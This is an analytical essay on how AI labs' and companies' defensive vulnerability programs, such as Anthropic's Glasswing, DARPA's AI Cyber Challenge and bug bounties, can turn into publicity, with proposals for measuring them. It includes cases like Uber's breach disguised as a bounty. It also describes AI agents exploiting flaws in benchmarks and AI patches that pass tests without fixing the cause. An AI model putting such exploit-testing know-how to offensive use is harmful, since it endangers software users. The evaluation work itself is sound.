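Even a successful program could be too small to notice in these totals. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws it had found in open-source software. If attackers would otherwise have used 5% of those flaws, and every user installed the patches in time, the program stopped attackers from using about 31. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws rose by about 45 from one half-year to the next, and Google's zero-day count fell by 22 in 2024 and rose by 12 in 2025, and nobody can fully explain these changes.

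## How do security programs turn into publicity?

Nobody can measure how many break-ins a defensive program has prevented, so the company that runs it must choose something else to publish. Large numbers that are available early make the best announcements. A company can therefore gain a reputation for security that its program hasn't earned, even if every figure it publishes is true.

### Discoveries instead of fixes, promises instead of spending

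A company can announce a flaw as soon as it finds one, but a fix may take months and often depends on somebody else. In its October 2026 announcement, for example, Anthropic said that its Glasswing partners had verified 129,000 flaws, but not how many they had fixed.

Ordinary bug bounties have the same problem. Katie Moussouris persuaded Microsoft and the Pentagon to start paying for bug reports, and her company now manages and advises on such programs. In Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, she says she often finds "a big pile of unfixed bugs", sometimes at publicly traded companies with plenty of security staff. Such a company can truthfully advertise that it pays researchers to find its flaws even if it leaves many of them unfixed.

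Promises of money also make good announcements, because they get news coverage on the day a company makes them and few people later check what happened to the money. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing. That would still be true if partners used only $5 million. OpenAI has reported how many projects its $1 million grant fund supported, but not the grant amounts. Alpha-Omega is more open, because it publishes what it paid out each year.

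### Data that outsiders can't check

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He was glad that the model was finding flaws, some of them dangerous, but thought it strange that almost none had a patch. He suspected something was wrong with the data, though he couldn't tell what, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing the details.

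The missing patches are fairly easy to explain, since most of the 90-day disclosure period remained and volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Schneier's complaint about the data is stronger. Outsiders can now roughly follow Anthropic's open-source reports through its dashboard and ledger, but not its partners' results. Readers can't tell how many partners helped find the 129,000 flaws, or whether a few partners found most of them.

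Schneier also blamed the press for repeating Anthropic's claims until everyone believed Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which he called "just not true". One of his readers, Chris Drake, correctly replied that Schneier couldn't know that without the unreleased data. To settle the question, somebody would have to give several models the same code and budget, then have people check the results without knowing which model produced them. Anthropic could run this test safely by using flaws that software makers have already patched, as long as the patches came out after the models' training data ended.

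Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence. Google says it stopped attackers from using a flaw in SQLite but refused to explain how, and an explanation might have taught other attackers how to avoid its monitoring. But the same refusal would also protect an exaggerated claim from scrutiny. A useful test is whether the missing fact would help an attacker. The location of an unpatched flaw would, but the number of partners who answered a survey would not.

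### Paying for silence

On March 26, 2019, the software engineer Jonathan Leitschuh privately told the video-call company Zoom that a flaw in its Mac application let a malicious website put a visitor into a call with the camera on. He suggested a quick fix and gave Zoom 90 days before he would publish. By the next day he had turned down a reward because Zoom's terms would have barred him from publishing even after a patch, according to his timeline, which Santa Clara University reproduces in an ethics case.

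Zoom took 10 days to confirm the flaw and held its first meeting about a patch on June 11. When the deadline arrived on June 24, Zoom had made only the quick fix that Leitschuh had proposed at the start, according to his account, quoted in Schneier's *Zoom Vulnerability*. Leitschuh published in July and also revealed that the application left a small web server on people's computers that could reinstall Zoom after they had removed it. Following criticism, Zoom announced a patch for that feature the next day, according to CyberScoop's *Zoom flaw could enable hackers to activate Mac webcams without permission*.

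Zoom had judged the camera flaw low risk, and no one had reported an attack. But if Leitschuh had taken the money, Zoom could have counted him among the researchers it had rewarded, and its customers might never have heard about the flaw.

Zoom called its non-disclosure agreement (NDA) standard practice, and such terms are common. Kenway, François and colleagues, in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, found that companies on bounty platforms typically have a right to prevent disclosure. These companies also pay the platforms, which tends to make the platforms side with them on decisions about publication. The lawyer Kendra Albert, in *Everything Old Is New Again*, describes companies that send everyone who wants to report a flaw to a platform, where researchers must accept confidentiality before submitting anything. Some of these agreements forbid researchers from ever publishing, and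 Albert wants platforms and companies to ban those.

A 2020 investigation by the magazine CSO, copied on dotat.at, found that the bug bounty platforms' NDAs forbid researchers even to mention that a private bounty exists. Schneier, in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, quotes the security researcher Robert Graham from the same investigation. Graham thinks the more companies close off their bounties, the more the bounties become "about marketing rather than security".

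Researchers have little power to negotiate better terms. *Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens), a report based on interviews with bounty hunters, describes them as gig workers paid by the bug, under conditions that vary greatly between companies. *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) cites that report for the point that the large platforms turned flaws into a commodity by taking control of both the reward and the publication date. *The Disclosure Gap*, by the pseudonymous blogger binreaper (2026), compares the terms of five platforms and concludes that on most of them, nothing happens to a company that never fixes a flaw, while the researcher must stay silent.

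In practice, companies may be more flexible than their terms suggest. Plantin and Hurel interviewed 13 people who manage bounties for companies and found that they usually negotiate the publication date with the hunter. However, Plantin and Hurel recruited some of these managers through customer testimonials on the platforms' websites, so the interviewees may be more satisfied with the system than most managers.

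Moussouris points out that buying silence can also backfire. Companies pay only the first person to report a flaw, so anyone who finds it later has no reward to lose by publishing it. This could happen fairly often, because bounty hunters regularly find flaws that others have already reported. It happens less where researchers accept confidentiality before submitting, as Albert describes, because later finders have then agreed not to publish even though they aren't paid.

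The developer Matthew Garrett advises companies that want researchers to sign an NDA to consider why they want it. If they want to delay publication past 90 days, or prevent it entirely, he suggests checking whether the reward comes close to the value of what the researcher is giving up.

### A bounty instead of secure development

Moussouris complains more broadly that some companies use bounties to replace secure coding and proper testing. She calls this "bug-bounty Botox", as quoted in Dark Reading's *Why Bug-Bounty Programs Are Failing Everyone*. She thinks companies should treat each report as a symptom and, if hunters keep finding the same kind of mistake, find out why their developers keep making it.

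In an earlier talk, covered by Computer Weekly, she called paying for bugs a form of "virtue signalling". She said most rewards went to easy finds such as cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers through a website they trust. Suppose a company pays $500 each for 40 of these flaws in a year. It will spend that $20,000 again the next year unless its developers change how they write code. It can also announce the $20,000 as proof that it takes security seriously, even though the total would rise if its code got worse.

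Ellis and Stevens similarly warn that badly designed bounties can support companies that release unfinished software quickly and rely on poorly paid outsiders to find the problems.

Moussouris doesn't name the companies she has in mind or estimate how many there are, and her own firm sells the kind of advice she recommends. She also acknowledges that better programming languages and frameworks have made flaws like cross-site scripting harder to introduce. A company can also offer bounties while working to prevent flaws. Google raised its rewards in the same years that it was moving Android to memory-safe languages.

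### How Uber disguised a breach as a bounty

Uber's bounty program did not prevent the company from repeating a basic mistake. In 2014, a hacker found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub and used it to download data about tens of thousands of drivers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation. In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same type of key in the code there, and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people.

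The hackers emailed Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, on November 14, ten days after he testified to the FTC about the company's security. They had records on about 57 million users and wanted a large payment to delete them. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*). Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through the firm that ran its bounty program. In return, they signed NDAs that described their break-in as research and falsely stated that they had taken no data.

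The FTC later said this differed from a legitimate bounty because Uber had paid people who maliciously used the flaw to steal information about millions of others. Uber did not tell the victims for more than a year, until a new chief executive discovered what had happened, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. Meanwhile, the hackers had broken into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data too.

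In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. Anderson (2024) reports in *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief* that prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge refused because the case was the first of its kind.

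On appeal, Sullivan argued that the NDA had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony for him to conceal. The court rejected this in March 2025. Judge McKeown (2025), in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, wrote that the hackers needed permission at the moment they got in, and that their crime "could not be laundered through an NDA".

McKeown added that Sullivan's reading of the law could endanger real bounties. If a company could change its permission retroactively, it could also withdraw it, which might turn a researcher's past honest work into a crime. Thieves could steal data first and demand immunity as part of the ransom. The court did not decide whether a bounty program can authorize access in advance, a question that matters more to most researchers. It refused to rehear the case in November 2025, and the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for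 June 29 shows that the Court declined to hear Sullivan's petition.

One conviction can't tell us how often companies do this, because nobody hears about the disguises that work.

### What AI labs gain from defensive work

An AI lab that finds 500 flaws in other people's software demonstrates its model's abilities, whereas a browser maker that announces 500 flaws in its own product also admits to 500 mistakes. Higher flaw counts and severity ratings both make the model look more powerful. Claude rates its findings as more serious than maintainers do. This error makes the model look better, although nothing suggests that Anthropic intended it. Fixes are less useful as publicity because they mostly show the maintainer's effort.

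Withholding a model from the public can make it look even more powerful. Anthropic may have been right to restrict Mythos Preview, but as a result, few outsiders could test the model and find it disappointing.

Defensive programs also bring in customers. Anthropic set a price for Mythos Preview before its partners had used up their free credits, and it sells scans of customers' code through Claude Security. Suppose a lab spends $250,000 to provide a partner with credits that have a list price of $500,000. If the partner then pays $300,000 a year, and half of that is profit, the lab recovers its costs in 20 months, whether or not the partner has had fewer break-ins.

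A partner that keeps paying presumably thinks the product is useful, which is some evidence that it works. But buyers find security hard to judge, and some may renew because they fear what could happen if they stopped.

Publicity about dangerous AI models can add to that fear. AI labs partly resemble the firm in Kannan and Telang's model, which profits when non-subscribers are in danger, because warnings about AI-assisted attacks also give people a reason to buy AI for defense. Unlike that firm, Anthropic gives its open-source findings to maintainers for free, so the patches also protect people who have never paid Anthropic.

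### When secrecy, publicity and self-interest help

Secrecy protects users until a patch exists. Moussouris agrees, despite her criticism of NDAs. She co-wrote the international standard on disclosing vulnerabilities, under which as few people as possible should know about a flaw until the maker has fixed it. For the same reason, she opposes European rules that make companies tell governments about unfixed flaws. She objects to NDAs when companies use them to buy a researcher's silence and then leave the flaw in place.

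The threat of publicity can also get flaws fixed. *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (Schneier, 2025) argues that private reporting is a good idea only as long as researchers can threaten to publish everything. Zoom's response to Leitschuh fits this argument, and so does its handling of a second flaw, which hackers had found at an event in Singapore and Dropbox had passed on to Zoom. According to a news report preserved by the tracking site News Sniffer, Zoom took more than three months to fix that flaw, and former engineers said it did so only after another hacker, apparently Leitschuh, publicized a different flaw with the same root cause.

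Publicity can also attract money, as it did for OpenSSL after Heartbleed made headlines. Announcements about thousands of AI-found flaws could help maintainers in the same way, if the money goes to them and not only to more scanning.

Self-interest doesn't show that a program fails, either. Google and Mozilla pay for bug reports to protect their own browsers, and the study of Chromium and Firefox still concluded that finding and patching flaws makes attackers' work harder. Self-interest is most useful when the company that funds the program also suffers if attackers get in. But a lab that scans other people's software gets its publicity when it finds a flaw, and if the flaw is never fixed, the software's users bear most of the loss.

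### Judging a real announcement

Some choices make sense for a program that wants results but not for one that only wants attention. Google's Project Zero publishes a list of overdue flaws, even though most of those from early 2026 are in Google's own products. Alpha-Omega admitted that it had failed to spread good security practices to smaller projects. curl closed its bounty when false reports were taking up too much of its team's time, although the bounty had brought it good publicity.

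These cases suggest several signs to look for. The table applies them to Anthropic's October 2026 announcement of 129,000 flaws and the accompanying material the company published that month.

| Sign of a program run for results | Anthropic in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports fixes as well as discoveries | Not for the 129,000 partner flaws |
| Withholds only what would help attackers | No, it also left out how many partners had answered its survey |
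| Lets outsiders check the findings | Only for open-source flaws; partners verified their own |
| Publishes unflattering results | Yes, it acknowledged that cyber risk had not fallen enough |
| Puts resources into the slowest step | Partly; wider access helps defenders check flaws, but maintainers also need time |

Anthropic's admission that the risk remains high is weak evidence that it wanted more than good press. A lab that wanted only good press could have left the admission out, but a high remaining risk is also a reason to buy more protection. A count of fixed flaws would have been more convincing, and Anthropic could have requested it in the same survey where it was already asking partners how many flaws they had verified.

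## What would make an AI lab's defensive spending measurable?

An AI lab could measure most of what its defensive spending achieves, but only if it plans the measurements before it starts. Once a lab has scanned the projects it considers most important, nobody can tell how those projects would have done without the scan.

This plan covers seven quantities, from the easiest to measure to the hardest.

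| Quantity | Definition | Denominator | Who should hold the data | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff time | Cash paid, credits used (valued at what they cost the lab) and hours worked, including maintainers' hours | Amount promised | The lab and its recipients | Announce promises; value credits at list price |
| Valid findings | Distinct flaws that an outsider has reproduced | All candidates, or a random sample of them | Outside checkers | Check the most convincing candidates first; count repeats |
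| Fixes shipped | Correct patches in a released version | All valid findings, including unreported ones | Maintainers | Leave out unreported flaws; count patches that only hide the symptom |
| Fixes installed | Systems running the fixed version after 30 days | All systems that had the flaw | Software makers and firms that scan the internet | Count downloads; leave out devices that rarely update |
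| Remaining flaws | Estimated number of flaws still in the software | The estimate from before the program | Independent researchers | Estimate with two similar tools |
| Attacker cost | Typical cost of a first working exploit | The cost for the version from before the program | Testers the lab doesn't control | Test only with the model that found the flaws |
| Attacks prevented | Attacks expected without the program, minus actual attacks | Organizations at risk per year | Incident-response firms, insurers and governments | Count every blocked probe as an attack |

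### Money, findings and fixes

In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency DARPA, seven teams' AI systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in open-source software without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written for the competition, so they could calculate what share of those the systems found. A lab that scans real software can't calculate the share it finds because it doesn't know how many flaws the software contains.

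Even so, the first published percentages were wrong. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 flaws, of which the teams found 77% and patched 61%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the total to 63, which raises the results to 86% found (54 flaws) and 68% patched (43 flaws). The corrected text still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but that share is 80% (43 of 54).

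DARPA also advertised an average cost of about $152 per task. According to the slides, this is the cost per success, and a success could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, which implies about 2,360 successes, far more than the 54 planted flaws they found. *SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that several teams found the same flaws and that one team submitted over 1,200 inputs that all triggered a single flaw. Divided among the 43 patched flaws, the $359,000 comes to about $8,300 each, 55 times the advertised figure. Neither figure includes the teams' two years of development work.

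A lab should report how much of its funding recipients used, rather than how much it promised. In the final, the teams together had up to $350,000 in model credits and used about $82,000. A sponsor that reported the full amount would have overstated its contribution more than fourfold. The lab should also count maintainers' time. If it sends out 1,000 reports and each takes a maintainer four hours, the maintainers do about two years of full-time work that doesn't appear in the lab's budget.

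Outsiders should check a random sample of candidate findings to measure what share are valid. Anthropic's outside firms started with the more serious candidates instead. A random sample of 400 from the candidates they haven't checked would give the share that are valid to within about five percentage points. At two hours each, checking them would take only 800 hours.

Counting correct patches also takes human review. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two AI patching tools, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, then had two experts examine every patch that passed the automatic tests. Of those patches, 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%) were wrong. Some stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without removing its cause. Another prevented a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The two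 highest-scoring teams in the competition did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. All of these tools ran on models from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Still, a lab that counts every patch that passes the tests will overstate its fixes by an unknown amount.

Installation is harder to track because the data belong to whoever distributes the software. Anthropic cautions on its dashboard that its count of patches doesn't guarantee that many users have installed them. Suppose a program runs on 1 million computers, 700,000 of them check for updates, and 630,000 install the patch within 30 days. The maker could report a rate of 90%, but only 63% of all the computers would have the patch. Download counts can also overstate installation, because automated systems often download the same version many times.

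### How many flaws are left?

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and it works for flaws too. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m on both lists, the estimated total is

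n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one search finds 200 flaws and the other 150, with 30 in common. The first search found 20% of the flaws on the second list (30 of 150), so it probably found about 20% of all flaws. That puts the total at about 1,000. Together the searches found 320 different flaws, which leaves about 680 that neither found.

The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 30 flaws. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 978, with a 95% range of about 700 to 1,250.

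Shared blind spots are a more serious problem than random error. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the simple formula assumes every member of the population is equally likely to be found. If the software also has 500 flaws that neither tool can detect, the two lists don't change, so the estimate stays at 1,000 even though the true total is 1,500. Two AI models trained on similar data could easily share such a blind spot.

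The estimate is also too low when some flaws are merely harder to find than others. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws and found 30 of the 40 in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java. If two teams working independently each had these success rates, each would find 34 flaws, and about 23 would be on both lists, nearly all of them in C. Because the easy flaws overlap so much, the formula would estimate a total of 50 flaws (34 × 34 / 23.2), when there are really 63.

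Using very different tools reduces this problem but can make the estimate too high if the tools specialize in different kinds of flaw, because their lists then hardly overlap. For example, in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, Claude Opus 4.6 found every database-injection flaw on Snyk's reference list but none of the cross-site request forgeries, which trick a logged-in user's browser into sending unwanted requests. Researchers should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of flaw where they have enough findings.

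Running more searches also improves the estimate. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), software inspections need at least four inspectors for a suitable estimate of the number of defects. A lab could run four searches, using its own model, a competitor's model, a fuzzer and a human audit.

Researchers can also test the method on software whose flaws they already know. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments by Briand and colleagues, who put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents before professionals inspected the documents. DARPA's planted flaws could serve the same purpose for AI tools.

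*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) instead proposes estimating the chance that a user runs into an undiscovered defect. This makes sense for ordinary bugs but less for security, because attackers look for the rare inputs that ordinary users never try.

### Comparing scanned projects with those still waiting

A lab that can't scan every project at once could scan them in random order, a design called a staggered rollout. Suppose 400 projects are eligible and the lab scans 100 each quarter. After six months, it has scanned 200 and the other 200 are waiting. Because the order was random, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so a large difference between them is probably due to the program.

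Google's study of higher bug bounty rewards is a partial model because it had comparison programs. But Google chose which program got the increase, so the programs may have differed in other ways.

Scanning projects in random order needn't delay help overall, because the lab scans just as many each quarter. A few projects may be too important to wait, and the lab can scan those first and leave them out of the comparison. It should also report every flaw as soon as somebody confirms it, so that a project's place in the order delays only the search for flaws.

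Projects have to stay in their assigned group even if their maintainers turn down the scan. Otherwise the scanned group would lose projects with overworked maintainers, and the program would seem to help more than it does.

Comparing the two groups also requires a fair measure of security. The number of published CVEs won't work, because scanning a project produces CVEs. A separate team could instead spend the same amount of time and money searching a random 40 projects from each group. If it finds an average of three serious flaws per waiting project and two per scanned project, the program has removed about a third of the serious flaws that such a search can find. The team would have to tell maintainers about those flaws, which has the same effect as a scan, so the waiting projects it searched must then leave the comparison.

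Projects also affect each other. When a scanned library gets a fix, waiting projects that use it benefit too, which makes the program look less effective than it is. The lab can reduce this effect by assigning projects that share a lot of code to the same group. Attackers may also switch from scanned projects to waiting ones. The gap between the groups would then grow even if the total number of attacks stayed the same, so researchers need to track that total as well.

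### Why counting attacks takes so many flaws

Comparing how many flaws attackers used in each group would be more convincing. The lab finds the flaws in waiting projects when it eventually scans them, and researchers can then check whether attackers had already used any. But attackers use so few flaws that this comparison needs a very large sample.

Suppose attackers exploit 0.5% of the flaws in waiting projects and the program cuts this to 0.25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

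7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

flaws, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This comes to about 9,400 flaws per group, of which attackers would have used about 47 in one and 24 in the other. The real requirement is higher, because attackers who take an interest in a project may use several of its flaws.

Anthropic's 629 patched findings are far too few to show whether a program halves the number of exploited flaws. With that many flaws in each group, researchers would expect about three exploited flaws without the program and one or two with it, and chance alone often produces a gap that small.

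A single lab must therefore rely mostly on intermediate measures. If 50% of the systems in one group had a fix within 30 days and 60% did in the other, researchers would need only about 385 systems per group to detect the difference, assuming systems update independently. These measures can still mislead, because faster updating prevents few attacks if attackers mostly use stolen passwords. Several labs could check for this by pooling their data until they have enough exploited flaws to compare, but they would have to define a valid finding and a fix in the same way.

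### Has attacking the software become more expensive?

Researchers can estimate attackers' costs by attacking the software themselves. They run the same AI model with the same tools on a version from before the defensive program and one from after it, and record the cost of producing a working exploit for each. Because the results vary, they repeat the test many times. If a run reaches its budget of, say, $100,000 without producing an exploit, they record the cost as "over $100,000", because dropping failed runs would make attacks look cheaper than they are.

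The model should be newer than the one that found the flaws. These invented figures for one program show why:

| Typical cost of a first working exploit | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Version from before the program | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Version from after the program | Over $100,000 | $6,000 |

Measured with the older model, attacks became at least five times as expensive, but that was to be expected because developers had just fixed the flaws this model could find. With the newer model, the cost only tripled, from $2,000 without the program to $6,000 with it. Attackers who switch to the newer model therefore still pay less than the $20,000 they paid before the program. The program helped, but better AI models lowered the cost of attacks by more than the program raised it.

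Whether the balance shifts also depends on how much defenders spend. Tripling what attackers must spend to break into a product would be a bargain if it cost defenders $100,000, but probably not if it cost them $50 million. And attackers still pay only $2,000 to break into computers whose owners haven't updated the software.

A newer model may have an unfair advantage in attacking the old version if its training data described the flaws. Attacks on the old version would then look too easy, and the program too successful. Testers can avoid this by running the test before anyone publishes the details, or by choosing a model whose training data ended before then. DARPA's organizers wrote new flaws for the same reason.

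*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a test that could serve as a starting point. It covers 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. AI agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks. In the detection task, they had to find a flaw without being told where it was and write an exploit that worked on the vulnerable version but not on a patched one. In the other two tasks, they got a description of the flaw and had to exploit it in one and patch it in the other.

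| Agents | Flaws detected | Flaws exploited | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ready-made coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic | 5% to 12.5% | 32.5% to 57.5% | 87.5% to 90% |
| Five agents built for the test | 0% to 5% | 37.5% to 67.5% | 35% to 60% |

The coding agents were much better at patching than at exploiting, but this doesn't show that AI favors defenders. A patch counted as successful if it stopped the one exploit the researchers had prepared and the software still passed its checks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch may not fully fix the flaw or may break something else. The agents used models from early 2025, so the low detection rates are out of date.

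The headline dollar value can also mislead. *BountyBench* reports that the agents completed $69,508 worth of patching tasks, but this is the total for all eight agents, many of which patched the same flaws. The most successful agent completed $14,422 worth of patching tasks.

One of its experiments would be especially useful for measuring attackers' costs. When the agents were told what type of mistake to look for, the total value of the flaws they detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Testers could instead give a model the patch as a hint and measure how much cheaper the attack becomes, which would show how much a patch helps attackers against people who haven't installed it.

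### A public ledger and an outside audit

All of these measurements need a shared record. A public ledger should have one entry for each flaw, starting when the lab's model first flags a possible flaw, not when the lab decides to report it.

| Stage | What the lab should record | When it should be public |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | Date, model, cost of the search, and a hash of the details | The same day |
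| Outside check | Who checked it, the verdict, and the reasons for the severity rating | After the report to the maintainer |
| Report | Dates of the report and the maintainer's reply | Within a week |
| Fix | Date, fixed version, and whether a reviewer found the patch correct | When the fix comes out |
| Installation | Share of systems protected after 30 and 90 days | On those dates |
| Exploitation | Date of the first known attack | Once publishing it is safe |

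Anthropic's ledger already does part of this. Anthropic says it never removes a hash and that it crosses out errors in published advisory numbers but leaves them visible. It also explained why three of its totals fell in November. The ledger still needs work. Its labels don't match the dashboard and, as Garrity points out, it is updated in bulk, so its dates don't show when readers could first see an entry.

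The hashes also can't show that a flaw is real or that the lab posted every suspected flaw. An outside auditor with access to the original scan logs could check both.

The auditor should choose the entries to check. If 1% of a ledger's entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor should also compare announced spending with invoices and records of credits used, ask maintainers whether the listed fixes exist, and contact a random sample of partners. Partners may not want to publish a list of their flaws, but they could give the auditor their totals for flaws found, fixed and still open. The lab could then publish the combined figures and the number of partners behind them.

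To keep the audit independent, the lab should agree to the fee in advance and let the auditor publish the results without the lab's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. An auditor that also sells vulnerability data or AI security products would have its own reasons to want a high or low number.

### Which current rules would help?

New European rules should produce better data on exploited flaws. Since September 11, 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The duty also covers products that the maker no longer supports, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard,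 but makers don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws.

ENISA, the EU agency that runs the reporting platform, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the final report must include the flaw's severity, its impact and the date a fix became available. Such records could help show whether attackers used a flaw before or after its patch. But according to the guide site cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform launched without a field for the date when the maker learned of the attacks.

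The reports go to ENISA and national response teams, not to the public. The law requires ENISA to report on trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. A lab could get an answer sooner by giving ENISA a list of the flaws in each group of its staggered rollout and asking how many in each group had reports of attacks. ENISA would need to return only two totals, but it would have to check that the law's confidentiality rules allow even that. Some flaws would be hard to match because makers don't have to include a CVE number in their reports.

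The European Union's law doesn't require makers to report flaws they fix before anyone exploits them, which are the flaws a successful program catches. It does let anyone voluntarily report a near miss, an event that could have led to a security incident. The attack on SQLite that Google says it stopped might qualify. A confidential report would let a government agency examine the evidence without revealing Google's methods to attackers. However, the reporting platform did not accept voluntary reports when it launched.

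In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The agreement is voluntary, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing the December deadline.

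These auditors will monitor the safety of the companies' models, which is a different job from checking how many flaws in other people's software were fixed. But they will already be working with the labs, so extending their contracts to cover the ledger and the spending records should cost less than hiring a separate auditor.

Neither set of rules requires anyone to count installed fixes. The European law requires makers to tell affected users about an exploited flaw and what they can do about it, but not to find out how many of them update. An AI lab could require a software maker to report that number in exchange for free access to its models.
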